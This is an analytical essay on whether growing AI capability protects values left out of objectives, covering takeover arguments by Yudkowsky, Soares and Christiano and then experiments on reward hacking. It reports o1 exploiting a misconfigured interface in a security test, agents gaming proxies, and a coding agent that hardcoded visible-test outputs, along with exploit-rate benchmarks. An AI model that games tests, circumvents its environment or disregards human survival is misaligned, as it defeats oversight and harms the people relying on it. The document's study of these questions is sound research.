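His simplest answer is commercial. If a company built an AI that went off into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and training a system to solve hard problems also trains it to persist. His example is a security test of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The software o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the software and had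 it print the secret answer.

That is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, not evidence that a system will seek unlimited energy once the task is done. A company can sell a very persistent system that stops when it finishes. Yudkowsky replies that a system satisfied with "good enough" might still build a successor that isn't, since doing so would also be good enough. That is possible, but the argument shows only that such a system has no reason to avoid building one, so a designer would have to supply that reason.

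### Why gains from trade don't settle it

If a superintelligence won't give us sunlight, perhaps we could buy it. People who suggest this often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50.

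Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 25 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, which takes 45 hours. Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with what they wanted, and Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

The comparison between trading and not trading leaves out a third possibility, that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work. If Freedonia could save two by farming Sylvania's fields itself, and Sylvania couldn't resist, Freedonia would do better by taking the fields. The arithmetic is also based on Sylvania's workers always being there, but nothing in it guarantees that their labor will earn them enough to live on.

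To buy their sunlight from a superintelligence, people would have to use the light to make something the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. They would also have to be the cheapest source of it. Arnault might get more than $77 worth of pleasure from a particular cookie, but he won't pay $77 for it if a shop sells the same cookie for less.

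This is a strong reply to anyone who treats comparative advantage as a guarantee. It still leaves room for trade when taking things by force would bring heavy losses, which is how most trade between unequal countries survives today. An AI system that must respect property law, or that would face serious resistance, has more reason to trade than one that can take what it likes. So the argument about trade, like Drexler's, depends on how damaging a fight would be.

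### How little kindness would be enough

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback, disagree about whether a superintelligence would give people any weight. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a truly indifferent superintelligence would destroy humanity for at least two reasons. It could use the energy in living things as well as the energy in the Sun. It would also have a motive to remove people before they built another superintelligence that might compete with it.

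He then considers the hope that an AI would care about people at least slightly. He replies that making it do so is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want. His claim is about what a system still cares about once it is extremely capable and has thought its values over, so friendly behavior in today's systems doesn't refute it.

In the discussion below the essay, Christiano asked for quantities. He guessed that an AI could increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth by killing everyone. Keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year, a very small loss over the life of the universe. He added that an advanced civilization could guard against human interference using very few resources. Another participant pointed out that even several superintelligent guards per person wouldn't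 need much energy compared with what people's bodies use.

If the gain is that small, a very slight preference can outweigh it. Christiano notes that most people would give up far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, which is about $100 a year for the whole world, for causes such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks that preferences form messily, and that it would be natural for an AI to care a little about the civilization that created it and dealt with it. He doesn't know of any convincing model of an AI mind that would make us confident it doesn't care at all. But an AI could also mildly dislike people, and it would give up just as little by acting on that.

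In reply, Soares concedes that an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but he doubts that this would protect the people who exist. Humans who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, or adjust it to their own taste. An AI that cared about humanity in the same way might keep an improved copy and dispose of the original.

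Soares's position holds only if the AI has no concern or directs it at something other than living people. Christiano's holds only if the AI's concern is directed at least roughly at living people and acting on it continues to require giving up very little. What the AI cares about is probably harder to settle than how much it would have to give up, because nobody can yet inspect the values of a superintelligence, while the second question depends on circumstances that people can at least describe.

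One such circumstance is competition between AI systems, which Christiano considers the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A few days' delay would hardly matter to a single system with no rivals, but it could decide a war between two. If sparing people raised a system's chance of losing such a war by one percentage point, its expected loss would be 1% of everything at stake, or ten million times as much as a billionth. That loss grows with the size of the prize. Soares expects less of this kind of conflict because he thinks one AI could gain a decisive lead quickly.

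Christiano also considers the side effects of rapid industry, such as a ruined climate, a more plausible danger than collectors around the Sun. Despite his argument about kindness, he put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50% in the same discussion. In a November 2026 interview, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Another participant in the discussion below Soares's essay first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to about 20%. These are personal judgments, but they support neither the view that abundance will protect us nor the view that everyone will certainly die.

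### What a small weight buys

Simple algebra shows when a slight preference for an omitted value is enough to protect it. Suppose a system divides a budget B between its own goal, which gets p, and the omitted value, which gets k, so that p + k = B. The system may still have learned some concern for the omitted value in training, and w is the weight of that concern.

If both values have diminishing returns, the system might maximize log p + w log k. At the best division, moving a little more from p to k no longer helps, so 1/p = w/k. This gives

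k = wB/(1 + w).

For any w above zero, k grows in proportion to B. A weight of one billionth would secure about a billionth of the Sun's output, a little over twice what Earth now receives. A weight of one trillionth would secure only about 1/450 of Earth's present sunlight. The planet would freeze, although that much power could still meet the bodily energy needs of more than 400 times today's human population.

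If neither value has diminishing returns, the system might maximize p + wk. Moving one unit from p to k then changes its score by w − 1, which is a loss whenever w is below one. The system therefore leaves k at zero for every B, whether it gives people no weight or 99% of the weight it gives its own goal.

Two mixed cases fall between these. In the table, w is 0.01.

| What the system maximizes | Best k | k when B = 100 | k when B = 10,000 |
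|---|---|---|---|
| log p + w log k | wB/(1 + w) | 0.99 | 99 |
| p + wk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p + w log k | w | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| log p + wk | B − 1/w, once B is above 1/w | 0 | 9,900 |

When only the omitted value has diminishing returns, the system keeps a fixed amount of it and puts all further growth toward its own goal. That may be fine if the fixed amount is enough to live on. When only the system's own goal has diminishing returns, the omitted value gets nothing at first, then gets all further growth once the system has enough for its own goal. Abundance helps the omitted value most in this last case.

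Christiano's argument can work even for a system whose own goal has constant returns, if the system treats human survival as a single thing with a fixed value. It will then give up the resources needed for human survival whenever it values survival more than those resources. Yudkowsky's system has w = 0, so every row of the table gives k = 0 or lets k fall to its floor. The size of B matters a great deal in the first and last rows, but only if the system is not indifferent to humans.

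### Signs of a weight in present systems

Researchers have begun testing existing models for this kind of concern. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models would show consideration for other AI models in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most consideration. It was the most likely to support a distressed subagent, a model working under its direction, and it helped more when it had to give up less to do so.

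A system with a small positive weight would behave like that. But the recipients were other models, so the result doesn't establish how Opus 4.8 would treat people. Opus 4.8 also favored models from its own family, which is a discouraging sign for anyone outside it. Cassel and colleagues say they measured *apparent* regard, since a model may act considerately for reasons other than regard.

A smaller test bears on Soares's worry about improved copies. In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models about the long-term future. Their answers were relatively accepting of digital minds replacing biological humans if the welfare gains were large enough, in some cases even when the change wasn't voluntary. The test took about two weeks to build and cost less than $20 to run, and answers to written questions may not predict conduct. Still, the results illustrate how a system can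 favor welfare in general without protecting the people who now have it.

Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about later AI systems from how current ones behave. This was one of the main disagreements between Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind in a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Soares explained his pessimism on the podcast Clearer Thinking by comparing AI training to evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for fatty food, which led them to eat well while such food was scarce. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and the same taste led them to eat badly. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI to fail in a similar way when systems gain new options.

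In both this comparison and the invented example of a system that learned to convert m into p, a proxy did no harm until better options appeared. The comparison is weaker as a forecast, because evolution couldn't anticipate junk food or correct people's tastes once it arrived, whereas developers can test a system on new options and retrain it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different objection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), where he argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, people don't need a superintelligence to love them in every imaginable circumstance, but they do need to know which situations it will face, and a more capable system will face more of them.

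### When protection comes from outside the objective

An omitted value can also benefit from abundance if someone can bargain for it. In John Nash's bargaining model, two parties get nothing unless they agree, and they choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. A common extension for parties of unequal strength maximizes p × kʷ instead, where k is the weaker party's share and w is now its bargaining power relative to the other party's. This is equivalent to maximizing log p + w log k, so the weaker party again gets wB/(1 + w).

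Bargaining power can therefore substitute for kindness. A system that gives people no weight may still leave them a share if it needs their agreement, and that share grows with the total. Drexler's two parties are safe from each other because each needs the other's agreement, while Yudkowsky's humans are in danger because they have nothing to withhold.

Abundance protects an omitted value in two fairly specific cases. In the first, the system gives the value some weight, and diminishing returns make even a small weight matter. In the second, people who care about the value can bargain or resist, and a fight would put enough of the gains at risk to make sharing the better choice.

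But the technology that raises B may also lower w. Fortune (2026) reported a related remark by Altman that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labor and capital. Suppose that workers and owners begin with equal bargaining power and divide a total of 100, so that each side gets 50. AI then raises the total to 1,000 but does so much of the work that the workers' relative power falls from 1 to 0.01. Their share is now worth 9.9, about a fifth of what they had before, even though the economy is ten times larger. To stay at 50, they would need a relative power of about 0.053.

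The example is exaggerated, since workers can also vote, own shares and receive public services, all of which give them bargaining power that doesn't depend on their labor. Others left out, such as forests and people not yet born, have no bargaining power. However large the total becomes, what they get depends on how much weight someone with power gives them.

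## Finding values that were safe only because no one could trade them

Much of what forests and future generations depend on has had no bargaining power behind it and has survived because nobody could turn it into something more profitable. This protection is easy to overlook and can end suddenly, as it did for the invented value m once a system could convert m into p.

To find such values in time, we can list what people care about, write down what has protected each item so far, and ask whether the new capability removes that protection.

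Soares describes very different protections in his answer to the objection that people, for all their power, haven't killed all the cows. He says this is partly because nobody knows how to take a cow apart and reassemble the material into something more useful than a cow. Laboratories are trying to grow meat without the animal, and if they succeed, the number of cows may collapse. Horses used to be safe because people needed them for transport, and their numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. The remaining horses are kept mostly because some people enjoy having them.

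Anyone who had asked in 1890 why there were so many horses could have seen that a machine that pulled carriages would threaten their numbers. Predicting how many horses people would keep out of affection would have been much harder. The comparison shows that usefulness and other people's lack of skill are unreliable protections, but it doesn't show that anyone will build an AI with a reason to take people apart.

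### Four restraints on competition

People may give up a value even when none of them wants to lose it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), explains this with a principle about competition. Suppose rivals all want more of one thing, such as profit, and a chance arises to get it by sacrificing something else. Rivals who take the chance do well, and those who refuse lose ground to them. Once everyone has taken it, they stand roughly where they stood before relative to each other, but the sacrificed value is gone. (Moloch, a god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children in return for victory, is his name for this process.)

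One of his examples is an island that can feed ten thousand rats, some of which make art. A group of rats that gives up art has more time to find food and leaves more descendants. After enough generations there is no art, although no rat wanted that.

Alexander lists four things that have kept this from happening everywhere, and argues that technology threatens all of them.

The first is spare resources, which let rivals pursue things that don't help them win. Technology has so far supplied these resources, but Alexander expects this to reverse if it also makes new rivals easy to create, for example by copying minds that run on computers. This is also a problem for Drexler's argument, because his model has a fixed number of parties. If total resources and the number of parties both grow a thousandfold, the average share stays the same.

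Physical limits also restrain cruelty. A slaveholder who denied his slaves food and sleep would soon get less work out of them, so he has a reason to allow them some of both. Stimulants could reduce how much he has to allow, and a robot that never sleeps could do the work instead, which would remove his reason to keep anyone fed.

Competition can also serve people directly, since companies need customers and politicians need votes. Alexander considers this restraint fragile and uses the example of a coffee plantation in Ethiopia to explain why. The first two rows of the table follow his example. He also mentions a rare bird that lives on the land, and the third row supposes that the land has been too steep to farm.

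| Value | What has protected it | What could remove the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' health | People stop buying coffee that makes them ill | A harmful pesticide that customers don't know about |
| Workers' pay and conditions | The plantation needs workers, and they can leave | A surplus of workers, or a robot that picks coffee |
| The bird's habitat | Farming the slope costs more than it earns | A machine that farms steep land cheaply |

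The robot leaves customers' protection intact but removes most of the workers' protection, so a new capability needs to be checked against every row.

The last restraint is coordination through laws, customs, unions and other enforceable agreements. Technology helps people find each other and organize, but it also enables trade that no government can trace. Alexander thinks a superintelligence would have more power than everyone who tried to coordinate against it.

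His essay is a good guide to where protections may fail but a much weaker guide to how quickly they will, because he argues from examples and doesn't measure any of the four.

### Limits on human nature

Two years earlier, *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) had applied a similar argument to people. It starts with a 1967 experiment in which biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying it. He moved some of the copies to a fresh dish and repeated the process many times. The RNA no longer needed to produce a protein coat, so the strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220.

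Sotala suspects that much of human nature could disappear as the missing 95% did. We have separate minds because nobody can link brains. We live with our desires because we can't edit them, and we do our own thinking because we can't yet hand all of it to software. Employers hire many different people because they can't copy the best worker a million times. If technology removes one of these limits, people who keep the old trait may lose out to people who drop it.

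The experiment shows what selection does when only copying speed matters. Human societies reward many other things, and selection among people is slow. Sotala says that fish in a dark cave may take a few thousand years to lose their sight. His argument applies more directly to AI systems, including language models that compete for audiences, because a company can copy or replace a model within hours.

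In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai describes a danger that doesn't depend on competition. He suggests that even a well-meaning AI could give people power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their values no longer lead to sensible choices. It could also offer them options that are irresistible to part of their motivation. On this view, some of our good judgment has been safe only because nobody could offer us anything that would overwhelm it.

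### Why competition may spare more than Alexander expects

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to Alexander within a week. Armstrong (2014) argues in *Moloch* that competition doesn't have to destroy everything else people value, because contests differ in what it takes to win. Some are "or" contests, where enough of one quality makes up for a lack of another, and others are "and" contests, where the winner needs a minimum of each.

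Suppose a political party has 100 days to divide between its appearance and the substance of its policies, and a day spent on appearance wins more votes than a day spent on substance. In an "or" contest, the party does best by spending all 100 days on appearance. But if voters reject any party that spends fewer than 20 days on substance, the best split is 80 days on appearance and 20 on substance. More intense competition then pushes parties toward that split, including parties that would have preferred to do less work on policy.

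This answers the claim that competition must strip away everything else. But the minimum protects only 20 days of substance, and only while voters can recognize substance. An AI system that produced impressive policy papers with no thought behind them could turn the "and" contest into an "or" contest. When a value depends on a minimum like this, we should ask whether the new capability makes the minimum easier to fake.

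A commenter on Armstrong's essay doubted that parties were a good model for humanity, because a society that keeps room for other values might be overrun by one that doesn't. Armstrong accepted the point but wondered whether a ruthlessly efficient society would also have to be highly coordinated, which might push it in other directions.

Armstrong also thinks Alexander neglects how technology spreads information. If journalists or bloggers learn that a plantation's pesticide is making customers ill, the plantation will suffer. Another commenter replied that the US food industry had successfully lobbied for laws against filming how it treats animals, and that companies can outspend bloggers in court. Armstrong answered that such laws are themselves a form of coordination, which complicates the issue. AI will probably make harmful practices easier both to detect and to hide, and it is hard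 to say in general which effect will be larger.

### Kindness and contracts

Critics also object that Alexander assumes too much selfishness, and that people who were even 5% less selfish could escape many of his traps. We can check this with one of his examples. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Every farm without a filter costs each farm on the lake $1 a month, so if nobody has a filter, nobody earns anything. Filters cost $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others fall to $699.

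Suppose an owner cares about his neighbors enough to count each dollar they lose as five cents of his own. Switching off the filter saves him $300. It costs him $1 directly, and he counts the losses to the other 999 farms as about $50 more, so he would still switch it off. To keep it on, he would have to count each dollar they lose as about 30 cents.

Contracts work better. The owners can sign an agreement that takes effect only if everyone signs, and ask a court to fine anyone who breaks it. Even completely selfish owners have a reason to sign, because otherwise they earn nothing, although one might hold out for a payment. Unlike rats and RNA, people can foresee a trap and change the rules. They also tend to meet the same neighbors repeatedly, which gives them another reason to cooperate.

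All this is encouraging for a lake where a nearby court can enforce agreements. It helps less when the harm is global or comes before anyone has agreed on a contract. For a value that depends on coordination, the useful questions are whether people can still see who breaks the agreement and whether they can still do anything about it.

### A free road that makes everyone late

New options can also hurt people who leave nothing out of their objectives and make no mistakes. The mathematician Dietrich Braess published the best-known example in 1968, and Futility Closet's *Braess’ Paradox* (2016) gives a version with 4,000 drivers.

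The drivers all travel from Start to End, through either A or B. The legs from Start to A and from B to End each take T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on that leg. The legs from Start to B and from A to End always take 45 minutes each. The drivers split evenly, with 2,000 on each route, so each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Planners then add a link road from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to use it gets to End in about 40 minutes, so others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the leg from Start to A takes 40 minutes, which is still faster than the 45-minute leg from Start to B. Likewise, the leg from B to End takes at most 40 minutes, while the leg from A to End takes 45. Everyone therefore drives from Start to A to B to End, which takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes.

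No driver can avoid this alone. *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from HEGL, a mathematics laboratory at Heidelberg University, shows that a single driver who returned to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

The same formulas can be used for other amounts of traffic. All times are in minutes.

| Drivers | Without the link | With the link, each driver choosing | With the link, best possible average |
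|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | 56.3 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 | 64.7 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

In light traffic the link is an excellent idea. In very heavy traffic nobody uses it, and in between it makes everyone late.

The last column can never be worse than the first column of times, because a planner who controlled every car could leave the link empty. With 4,000 drivers, the planner would do slightly better by sending 500 of them over the link. Those 500 would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5. This would shorten the average trip by about 19 seconds, but it might be difficult to persuade the 3,500 to accept the longer trip.

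If each of the 4,000 drivers had an AI assistant that found its owner the fastest route, they would all still take 80 minutes. Smarter assistants wouldn't help, because each one already finds the best route for its own driver. To shorten the trip, the assistants would need to work toward a common goal or follow a common rule, such as a toll on the link.

Selfish driving also can't raise the total travel time more than a third above the best possible when the time on every road either rises linearly with traffic or stays constant. In this example, the increase is about 24%. Other kinds of congestion have no such limit. The example proves that extra capacity can harm perfectly rational agents, but how often AI agents will meet this pattern depends on the networks and markets they work in.

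### Growth that makes a country poorer

Similarly, *Immiserizing Growth* (Bhagwati, 1958) showed that a whole country can produce more and end up poorer, because its extra exports push down the price it gets for them.

Suppose a country sells 100 tons of coffee at $10 a ton, for $1,000. Better farming raises the harvest to 120 tons, but the price falls to $8 and the country earns only $960. Each farmer is too small to affect the price, so each sells everything.

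This happens only under strict conditions. It is more likely if the country makes little of what it imports, and if its consumers and producers barely respond when imports become more expensive. Even then, either foreigners must give less in total when the country offers them more, or growth must reduce the country's own production of the goods it imports, or both.

Bhagwati (1969), in *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare*, later explained several such cases with one idea. A distortion is a market failure or a policy that keeps an economy from its best outcome. When growth takes place under a distortion,

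change in welfare = gain under the best policy − increase in the loss from the distortion.

The first term is always positive in the cases he considers, but the second can be larger. In the coffee example, the distortion is that nobody accounts for the country's effect on the world price. The correct policy is a tariff that accounts for this effect by restricting trade. If the country limited its exports to 100 tons, it would still earn $1,000 and have 20 tons left over.

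The economist Harry Johnson found a case that needs the opposite remedy. In his example, a country that can't affect world prices has a tariff, and growth can make the harm from the tariff worse. The correct policy is to abolish the tariff. In both cases, the country is certain to gain from growth once it adopts the right policy, but somebody has to identify the distortion first.

Bhagwati's subtraction also applies to the drivers. The link improved the best possible average by 0.3 minutes but raised the loss from uncoordinated driving from zero to 15.3 minutes, leaving everyone 15 minutes worse off. The subtraction also applies to the invented value m, where the best possible total didn't change but the loss from the incomplete objective grew by 4.

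Bhagwati's results are about trade, so they apply to AI only by analogy. An incomplete objective resembles a distortion, and the analogy suggests that a flaw that does little harm today may do much more when a system becomes more capable. In one standard trade model, growth is more likely to do harm if the expanding industry has a much higher tariff than the others (Tokarick, 2016). The equivalent for AI would be capability growing fastest in the activity that the objective overvalues most. Tokarick also finds that harm generally seems less likely with more than two goods, so simple examples like the coffee one may exaggerate the danger.

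*Optimal Policies and Immiserizing Growth* (1969) describes a country that follows the best policy both before and after it grows, but still ends up worse off because foreign demand shifts against it in the meantime. Similarly, a bank could use a new AI system perfectly and still lose if the same system helps thieves even more. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that deeper understanding of the world keeps increasing our power both to improve it and to damage it. A search for newly exposed values therefore has to consider everyone who will have the capability, including people its developers never had in mind.

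## Measuring whether more capable systems cut more corners

We can only partly guess which values a new capability exposes, but experiments on trained systems can check the guesses. Most of these experiments look for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a proxy objective without doing what people wanted. A student who memorizes last year's exam answers and learns nothing else does much the same.

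More capable systems could cut either more corners or fewer. They can find shortcuts that weaker systems would miss, but they also need them less because they can more often do the job properly.

### Four things that usually change together

Suppose a software company replaces its coding assistant and finds that the new one more often passes the company's tests with code that doesn't work. The new assistant may be more skilled, and it may be able to take more kinds of actions because the company gave it more tools. The company may also be giving it longer tasks, and the assistant's developer may have trained it more heavily to pass tests. If all four changed at once, the company can't tell which one caused the problem or what to expect from the next assistant.

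A good test changes one factor (skill, action space, task length or training pressure) and keeps the other three fixed. Researchers can vary skill by giving the same tasks to models of different sizes, and action space by giving one model an extra tool or finer control. They can vary length by chaining tasks together, and training pressure by comparing copies of one model after different amounts or kinds of training. Length is especially hard to isolate because longer tasks also tend to be harder and to contain more parts that nobody checks.

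### The car that never merges

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt carried out an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward, in four simulated environments: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, blood glucose control for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward and recorded the true reward alongside each one. In the main experiments, they varied the size of the model by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

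As models grew, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies, abruptly under four of them. The type of flaw seemed to matter. The true reward fell under only one of the four proxies that gave the right values the wrong weights, but under three of the four that left out a value or replaced it with a different measure. It also fell under the one proxy that measured traffic on only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if omitting a value is usually more dangerous than underweighting it.

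In one of the traffic cases, the system controlled a car that had to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. People wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller models merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger models stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

An invented example shows why that scores well. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and an eleventh is on the ramp. If the eleventh car merges, all eleven travel at 25 meters per second, so the average speed is 25. If it stays on the ramp, the other ten travel at 30 and the average is 300/11, or about 27. Over three kilometers, staying put saves the other ten drivers 20 seconds each but keeps the eleventh from ever arriving.

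The COVID-19 case is closer to a real tradeoff. The proxy covered public health and the economy but omitted the political damage from restrictions. Larger models imposed strict rules earlier, before hospitals filled up, which kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low. This improved both specified values, but people would find such rules hard to accept while few were visibly ill.

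The abrupt falls are worrying because tests on smaller models gave little warning of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists the possibility that behavior changes suddenly with scale among the limitations of its risk assessment.

### Finer control and longer training

Pan and colleagues also changed the action space while keeping the model's size fixed. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the car's acceleration to coarse or fine steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed roughly flat while the true reward fell.

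This differs from the invented example, where the system converted m into p and the proxy at least gained something. A plausible explanation is that finer control gave the system many new plans with almost the same proxy score, and nothing in training favored the ones people would prefer. But the test covers only more precise versions of an existing action, and a completely new kind of action could have a larger effect or none.

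Greater skill can also help, as it did in Riverraid. The proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger models steered better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points. Both rewards rose, even though the proxy left out the score. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane safe but motionless at the start.

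A second Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Under this proxy, increasing model size did no harm, but longer training did. As training continued, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. So the effect of greater capability can depend on which kind of capability a researcher increases, even for the same game and proxy.

The count of five also depends on how the true goal is defined. In the glucose case, larger models lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a fall because they defined the true goal as the lowest expected cost for a patient with little money. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units, but many patients would pay more than $1,350 to avoid a visit.

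These systems learned a single task from scratch in a small simulated world, and the researchers chose the proxies because they were flawed. The results show that greater capability can lower the true reward, but five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often that happens.

### What coding agents leave unfinished

Programming offers better evidence about recent systems, because checking the work by computer takes little effort. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code with little help, on 30 programming tasks. The smallest task needs about 1,500 lines of code and the largest, an operating-system kernel, about 110,000.

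Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked one feature at a time. The researchers held back a second set of tests that combined the features, as real users would. The held-out tests required nothing beyond the specification. The measure of reward hacking is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

On a database task, for example, one agent's program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each command, and the parts couldn't share the information they needed to work together.

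All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so a developer who looked only at those would have thought them equally good, but their results on the held-out tests differed. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out results, though even the strongest still had one. These smaller gaps could still be large. Anthropic's coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points.

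Longer tasks had larger gaps. At the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 8 points for every doubling. The worst-case gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, which means a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and many long tasks go better than some short ones. A calculation from the benchmark's totals shows that the tasks also differ in more than length.

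| Task length | Tasks | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The long tasks have about nine times as much code as the short ones but almost the same number of visible tests, so *SpecBench* can't separate the effect of length from the effect of less thorough checking. This may not matter much to someone deciding what to delegate, since longer work usually gets checked less thoroughly and people can't carefully read tens of thousands of lines.

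More effort by the agents didn't reliably close the gap. An earlier version of the same work shows this more clearly because it followed agents over 100 rounds of improvement on 43 tasks, each of which was to speed up a small piece of code for graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of that piece alone, and the real goal was the speed of a complete program that used it. The success rate on the proxy was 26 points higher than on the real goal after 10 rounds, and 58 points higher after 100. The early rounds seem to have found most of the real improvements, and later rounds increasingly found changes that improved only the proxy.

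### Cheating or falling short?

Calling the whole gap "reward hacking" overstates how often the agents cheat. A program may fail the held-out tests because the agent took a shortcut, or because the agent tried to build the full program and couldn't.

*SpecBench* contains a clear case of the former. One agent was asked to write a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. Instead, it stored the correct outputs for the visible tests and looked them up. This version scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent discarded it because it kept whichever version did best on the visible tests.

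But Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures looked like the database, with parts that worked separately but not together. Weaker models could build the parts but not the whole, which also explains their larger gaps without assuming that they were scheming.

One experiment in *SpecBench* helps separate the two explanations. It added visible tests that combined features, so that agents had a reason to make the parts work together. If an agent had the ability but lacked the incentive, the gap should shrink. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, barely moved on several others, and rose by 25 points on the compiler task because the agent struggled to meet all the new demands at once. The database agents apparently already had the ability to do better, while on the other tasks the main problem was probably a lack of ability.

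Human review of a different benchmark also gave mixed results. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) examined 14 solutions to programming puzzles that passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacking, and three were partial methods that happened to work on the visible cases. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Held-out tests can also miss bad work, since a few partial methods passed them.

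A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so an agent that can't pass any tests appears perfectly honest. As agents become more skilled, we expect the gap to widen while they learn to pass the visible tests, and to narrow only once they can build the whole system.

Close human supervision doesn't remove the gap either. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler under continuous human supervision, using an established collection of more than 900 test programs as its target. On *SpecBench*, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted a faulty program it should have rejected. The target collection contained only valid programs, so it didn't check for this. The compiler's 14.5-point gap was still much smaller than the median gap of 55 points for unsupervised agents on the same task.

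The gap is best read as how much visible tests overstate the quality of the work. Its cause matters mainly for predicting what will happen next, because greater skill should fix failures caused by inability but may only make deliberate shortcuts more effective.

### Watching what agents do

Recording an agent's actions is another way to separate cheating from failure. Thaman (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* for 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing files. Each had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required step and inventing its result. Thaman scored success and exploitation separately, so an agent could get the right answer and still be marked as cheating.

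Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The table gives five of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved nearly the same share of tasks, but o3 exploited shortcuts in almost an eighth of its runs and Opus 4.5 in none, so capability alone evidently doesn't determine how often a system cuts corners.

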